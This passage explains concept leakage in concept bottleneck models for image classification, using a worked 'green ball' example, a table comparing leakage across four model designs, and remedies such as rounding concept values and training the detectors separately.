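Readers of the kidney rules know what haemoglobin is, and a laboratory has measured it. For photographs, a neural network has to detect the features used in the rules. A common test uses the bird photographs mentioned earlier, which people have labelled with features such as wing colour. Researchers have learned rules over these features with neural DNF models and with the entropy-based networks of Barbiero and others. The entropy-based networks pick out a few relevant concepts and turn them into logical formulas. A rule that begins "IF the wing is black" is informative only if the detector called "black wing" responds to black wings.

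*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes the general design, which is called a concept bottleneck model. A first network turns the image into a value for each concept, and a second part predicts the label from those values. If the values carry information that the concepts' names do not cover, researchers call this concept leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that identified men in photographs partly from the name of a basketball team, which it encoded in the value for "young".

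A single soft rule is enough to show how this works. Suppose the class is "green ball", but the only concept available is "green". The detector and the rule train together, and the detector learns to return these values:

| Object | Value for "green" | Correct at a cutoff of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Green ball | 0.95 | Yes |
| Other green object | 0.60 | Yes |
| Object that is not green | 0.05 | Yes |

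The detector for "green" makes no mistakes about color. The rule "IF green, THEN green ball" is false, since green sticks exist. But the program tunes the cutoff for the class, and any cutoff between 0.60 and 0.95 separates the green balls perfectly, because the value for "green" also depends on the object's shape. Rounding the weights changes nothing, because the only weight is already 1.

High accuracy for every concept therefore does not rule out leakage, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also stresses. The paper distinguishes task leakage, where a concept's value carries more information about the label than the true concept does, as in the example, from inter-concept leakage, where one concept's value carries extra information about another concept.

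*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured both kinds in four designs, using concepts that a program had discovered. Zero means no leakage.

| Design | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM, which represents each concept by several numbers | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM, a probabilistic version | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

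The standard model leaks about half as much as the two richer ones. These figures come from a single training run per design, so small differences mean little. The ECBM's low score is also misleading, because this model predicts the label directly from the image. Its prediction doesn't depend on the concepts, so they can have low leakage without explaining the prediction.

Measurements of leakage are uncertain. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates leakage by training a classifier on the concept values, and reports that the estimate depends on the choice of classifier. It tests the measure mainly on artificial data, where the true amount of leakage is known.

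The most direct remedy is to round the concept values before the rules use them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such "hard" models. In the example, green balls and green sticks would both get 1, and the rule would visibly fail on the sticks. The loss of accuracy would show that the list of concepts lacks "ball". Rounding does not stop every leak, because a detector's mistakes can also carry information if they occur mostly in one class.

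If the detectors are trained first, without the class labels, training no longer rewards the "green" detector for encoding shape. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez did this with the bird photographs. Unrounded values can still leak information about the class by accident. If the "green" detector's values are closer to 0.5 in dim pictures, and most pictures of one species are dim, a value of 0.6 gives a hint about the species.

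Leakage also means that correcting a value by hand can make the network misclassify an object. Suppose the detector gives a green stick only 0.60 for "green" and a person raises the value to 1. The new value is correct, but it exceeds the cutoff, so the network classifies the stick as a green ball.
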